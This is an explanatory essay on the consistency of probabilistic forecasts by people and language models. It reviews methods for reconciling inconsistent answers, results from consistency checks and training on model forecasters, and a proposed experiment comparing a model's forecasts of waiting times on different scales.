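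Taking the midpoint also assumes that the two answers are equally informative. Hess and Levine show that if each answer is the share of successes in a separate set of independent observations, the most likely probability is the average weighted by the number of observations. If the 50% came from 10 remembered cases and the 30% from 40, the result is 34%. This method suits the naïve sampling model, in which people answer each question from a small sample of memories, but not a question format that pushes everyone's answers in one direction. If the person believes 50%, and the second question lowered their answer to 30% because they started near zero and adjusted too little, the midpoint removes only half the error.

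The third repair is to average several people's forecasts, giving more weight to people whose own answers agree. Suppose a second person says 60% in both formats. If we count the first person's forecast as 40%, weighting both people equally gives 50%, and giving the consistent person twice the weight gives 53%. The unequal weighting assumes that people whose own answers agree also know more about the event. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* describes a version in which each person makes several related forecasts, and the analyst gives less weight to people whose forecasts are more inconsistent. Nobody can apply this to the two formats in the survey of AI researchers, because no respondent answered in both.

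### What adjustment guarantees

Adjusting the answers to the nearest consistent pair always improves their combined score, as the earlier example of de Finetti's criterion showed for answers of 50% and 30%. A picture explains why. Plot the answers as the point (0.5, 0.3). The consistent pairs lie on the diagonal, where both answers are equal, and so do the two possible outcomes, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The nearest consistent pair, (0.4, 0.4), is at the foot of the perpendicular from the original point to the diagonal. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the original point to either outcome is therefore

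(squared distance from the adjusted point) + 0.1² + 0.1².

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so the adjusted pair scores 0.02 better in total whether or not the event happens. With more events, the set of consistent answers is more complicated, but the gain is still at least the squared length of the adjustment. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends this result to other proper scoring rules, if the analyst adjusts the forecasts using the distance that matches the rule.

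The guarantee covers the total score, not the score of each answer. If the event happens, the person's original 50% would have scored 0.25, while the adjusted 40% scores 0.36. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the adjustment reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.040 to 0.025. But it also moves the first forecast from the correct value to one that is 5 percentage points too high, so someone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

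The guaranteed gain is also small compared with the errors that can remain once the answers agree. If the true probability is 80%, adjusting answers of 50% and 30% to 40% each improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 per answer, but leaves it 0.16 worse than a perfect forecaster's. Someone who answers 5% in both formats is consistent, but their expected score is 0.56 worse than a perfect forecaster's, more than three times the gap for the person who answered 50% and 30%.

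### Coherence and accuracy in people

People who follow the rules of probability tend to forecast better. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people understand and apply rules such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded performance, people with higher scores on the scale were more accurate. The scale explained accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

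A poster by Ho (2020) lists the five features the scale was designed to cover: probabilities for two outcomes, probabilities for three outcomes, time horizon, spatial distance and probability intervals. The time horizon items come closest to testing whether forecasts of arrival dates are consistent, but none of the five features involves asking about the same quantity on different scales. Ho's dissertation, *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, describes how several versions of the items were generated automatically, which lets researchers retest people with different questions.

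The questionnaire is separate from the forecasts, so its link with accuracy can't come from scoring the same answers twice. But the link doesn't show that making a person's answers agree would improve their forecasts. People who answer a questionnaire carefully may also look up base rates, and correcting the sums of someone who doesn't look them up wouldn't tell that person the base rates.

An experiment in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing the repairs themselves. Participants judged probabilities in two ways. In the direct method, they stated each probability. In the ratio method, they compared how likely events were, and the analyst derived the probabilities from the comparisons. If someone considers A twice as likely as B and B three times as likely as C, and exactly one of the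 three must happen, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Adjusting the answers to a coherent set improved accuracy in every comparison. This was partly expected, because the adjustment can't make the set of answers less accurate overall when accuracy is measured with a score that matches the adjustment method. Weighting people by their coherence carries no such guarantee, and how much it helped depended on how Fan and colleagues had elicited the probabilities and calculated the weights. It helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. The weights therefore partly reflected something specific to those questions, and an analyst who weights AI forecasts by consistency on general-knowledge questions should expect a smaller benefit.

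### Economists who got a second chance

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the first repair on a large scale. The survey collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. For quantities such as economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force, participants gave an overall forecast, a forecast for each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress), and the probability of each scenario.

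Seven checks flagged answers that looked inconsistent or implausible. One compared the overall forecast with the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by the scenario probabilities. This check was very loose, flagging an answer only if the two figures differed by more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% would pass unless their scenarios averaged more than 15% or less than −10%. But a tight check could have flagged consistent answers, because the forecasts were medians, and the overall median need not equal the weighted average of the scenario medians. For example, someone who gives a 90% probability to slow growth of about 2% and a 10% probability to rapid growth of about 8% has a weighted average of 2.6% but an overall median only a little above 2%.

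Another check required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. This rule does hold for medians. At any value below the lowest scenario median, the chance of an outcome that low is less than 50% in every scenario, and therefore also in their mixture, so the overall median can't be that low. The same argument shows that it can't be above the highest scenario median.

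Karger and colleagues emailed the experts and superforecasters who had flagged answers, explained the check and showed them those answers. The emails said that no changes were required and offered an extra $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. Afterwards, the researchers removed only the answers that still broke the rule about the range of scenarios. For the growth forecasts, this left 64 economists, 47 AI experts, 35 superforecasters and 261 members of the public. The public group lost 35% of its respondents, while the other groups lost between 7% and 10%. This difference doesn't measure skill, because the public hadn't been invited to revise their answers.

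| Median forecast in the rapid scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by 2030, economists | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth by 2030, AI experts | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Growth by 2050, superforecasters | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, AI experts | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050. The checks typically made growth forecasts slightly more cautious and labour forecasts slightly more extreme, so they didn't correct a common bias in one direction. The figures combine revisions with deletions, so they can't show how much people changed their minds. Nobody can score the forecasts before 2030, and the survey had no comparison group that reviewed its answers without seeing a flag. For now, the survey shows that researchers can remove many contradictions without changing a group's median much.

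### Logical checks on language models

Researchers have also tested language models for consistency, which they can do before anyone knows the outcomes. This is attractive for long-range forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that grading a model's ten-year forecasts means waiting ten years, because a model asked about the past decade would have learned the answers in training.

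As Yuan and colleagues recount, in early tests some models forecast that sports records would get worse over time, or gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues proposed ten checks, which cover paraphrases, opposites, implications, combinations with "and" and "or", and conditional probabilities. They measured violations both by the sure profit that a trader could make from the answers and by comparison with the random variation that a consistent but noisy forecaster would show. More consistent models tended to be more accurate.

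A later project shows that training for accuracy improves only some kinds of consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to train an open model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The reward depended on correct answers and well-judged confidence, with no reward for consistency. On a set of questions about events up to 2028, the trained model, OpenForecaster, had 15% lower violations than the original on the trader's measure and 4% lower on the other. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures.)

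Results for different question types vary widely around the average. On the trader's measure, violations fell by 75% for "and" questions, 67% for implications and 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for opposites. The rise matters for changes of scale, because comparing "a rate of at most 0.1 a year" with "a wait of less than ten years" requires handling opposites. A model's forecasts can evidently improve while its answers to opposite questions become less consistent.

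### Training a model to reconcile its forecasts

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve consistency and accuracy together. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, a November 2025 model that could search for news. For each question, another model wrote related ones about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The groups averaged about seven questions. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, with the reasoning behind them, and produce new probabilities. The training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts about equally.

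They tested their method on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. It improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or 9.3%, and reduced each kind of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. They also tested other methods and versions of theirs with parts removed. In the table, "sums" covers opposites and sets of alternatives, and "order" covers the chains. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
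|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 with a similar prompt instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers agree | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

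The second row is the best evidence on whether consistency causes accuracy. Removing the penalty left much more inconsistency but made no significant difference to the Brier score (p = 0.70). Most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The score still improved by 8.9% when the model read ten separate attempts at the same question instead of the related questions. When GPT-5.1 had to make its answers agree, they became fully consistent but less accurate.

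Adjusting forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved accuracy slightly when Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement on those questions. Part of the benefit may come from averaging out noise, since the adjustment uses about six other forecasts. Averaging ten runs of the same question improved accuracy more than twice as much as the adjustment did.

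The ten runs also show how much of the inconsistency was random. If the squared error in a sum is b² + v, where b is the systematic error and v is the variance between runs, then averaging ten independent runs leaves b² + v/10. For an event and its opposite, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 0.047 to 0.011, so about 85% of the original error was random, and the systematic part corresponds to sums that miss 100% by about 8 percentage points. For sets of alternatives, averaging reduced it only from 0.224 to 0.176, so about a quarter of the original error was random, and the systematic part corresponds to a miss of about 41 points.

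A pull towards 50% could explain the contrast. Yuan and colleagues note that language models tend to hedge in this direction. If a model moves every probability part of the way to 50%, an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because one rises by as much as the other falls. But moving the probabilities of four alternatives 40% of the way to 50% raises their sum from 100% to 140%. This is the same pull towards equal shares found in people, since equal shares in a yes-or-no question are 50% for each answer. If this explanation is right, pushing all the forecasts away from 50% should have corrected the sums, but it increased violations by 28%, possibly because it also magnified the random errors.

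FutureSearch views current models more favourably. It says that logical checks catch only very bad forecasters and that frontier agents rarely fail them outright. The two accounts may be compatible, because squaring gives great weight to rare, large errors. If the probabilities of opposite outcomes summed to exactly 100% in 95% of pairs and missed by 97 points in the rest, the mean squared error for opposites would still be 0.047.

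### Checks on whole distributions

All of these checks on language models compare the probabilities of separate events. Some cover parts of a distribution. A series of later and later dates tests whether the CDF ever falls, and a set of ranges tests whether the probabilities add up to 100%. But a model can pass every check on each scale and still give distributions that disagree between scales. It might give 50% to a wait of at most ten years and 50% to a longer one, then 35% to a rate of at least 0.1 a year and 65% to a lower one. Each pair adds up to 100%, but a wait of at most ten years is the same event as a rate of at least 0.1 a year, and its two probabilities differ by 15 points.

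*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) compared whole distributions from six tabular foundation models, which predict one column of a table from the others without new training for each table. It tested whether each model gave the same distribution when it was calculated in two ways. In one example, a model first predicted a wine's quality rating without knowing its colour. It then predicted the rating for a red wine and for a white one, and the researchers averaged these two distributions, weighting them by the model's own probabilities for the colours. The average should have matched the first prediction, but the two were very different.

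In a second test, the models predicted two columns together. A model can predict column A first and then B given A, or B first and then A given B, and both orders should produce the same joint distribution. Klötergens and colleagues measured the gaps by total variation. Every model failed both tests on all 17 datasets. For categorical columns such as wine colour, the average gap in the first test was at most about 0.06. For numerical columns, it was mostly between 0.05 and 0.14 in the first test and between 0.13 and 0.26 in the second. The gaps for categorical columns can't be sampling noise, because the researchers calculated them exactly.

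The true distribution passes both tests, so a gap proves that at least one prediction is wrong. Klötergens and colleagues show that the squared gap in the second test is no larger than the sum of the two joint predictions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth. A gap of 0.2 therefore means that the divergences add up to at least 0.04. A model with no gap can still be wrong, because both routes can lead to the same wrong answer. In the data, a model's accuracy was not strongly correlated with its consistency, although the newest and top-ranked model was also the most consistent at predicting categories.

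These tests change how a model reaches a prediction but not the scale of the variable. To test a change of scale, an experimenter could give a model the same table twice, once with waiting times in years and once in log years, and compare the predicted quantiles. There is little reason to expect a match from some models because of their design. For example, one of the six divides the target's range into bins of equal width, and bins that are equal in years are unequal in log years.

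### A direct test for language models

None of the studies of language models described here asks for one distribution on two scales. The procedure for people needs few changes. An experimenter would choose several hundred uncertain quantities that will become known within a few months of the model's training, such as the time until a product launch or a court ruling. The model would forecast each quantity in four ways:

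- quantiles of the wait in days
- quantiles of the base-10 logarithm of the wait
- quantiles of the rate, defined as one over the wait
- probabilities that the event happens within stated numbers of days

The experimenter would ask each question ten times in each format, using a fresh session and the same background information every time. The news articles would be fixed in advance, because a model that runs its own searches may find different evidence in each session. The stated numbers of days should vary between runs so that they don't act as a hint. The experimenter would then convert all the answers to days and compare the CDFs at dates chosen beforehand.

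The ten runs separate the effect of the format from noise. Let d be the difference between the average probabilities in two formats at some date, and let s₁² and s₂² be the variances between runs. The squared systematic gap is then estimated by

d² − s₁²/10 − s₂²/10.

If the averages are 50% and 40% and both standard deviations are 10 points, the estimated squared gap is 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008, which corresponds to a gap of about 9 points. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 4.5 points, so one question is weak evidence, but a gap in the same direction across hundreds of questions would be clear evidence.

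The same experiment could test the repairs. In a new session, the experimenter would show one version of the model its first forecast restated on another scale and let it revise the forecast. A second version would get the same chance with the forecast on its original scale, to control for the benefit of reconsidering. The experimenter would then score both against the outcomes, along with the mechanical adjustment and an average of the same number of runs in one format. Restating the forecast would help in itself only if it scored better than both reconsidering on the original scale and the average.

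Earlier researchers trained probes, simple formulas that read a probability from a model's internal activity, so that the values for a statement and its opposite would add up to 100%. Hess and Levine also suggest looking inside the model, but with several probes and many related statements, which could include descriptions of one event in years and in rates. If the probes found consistent probabilities, that would be a reason to say that the model has a belief behind its differing answers. If they didn't, the model might have no single belief, or the probes might have missed it.
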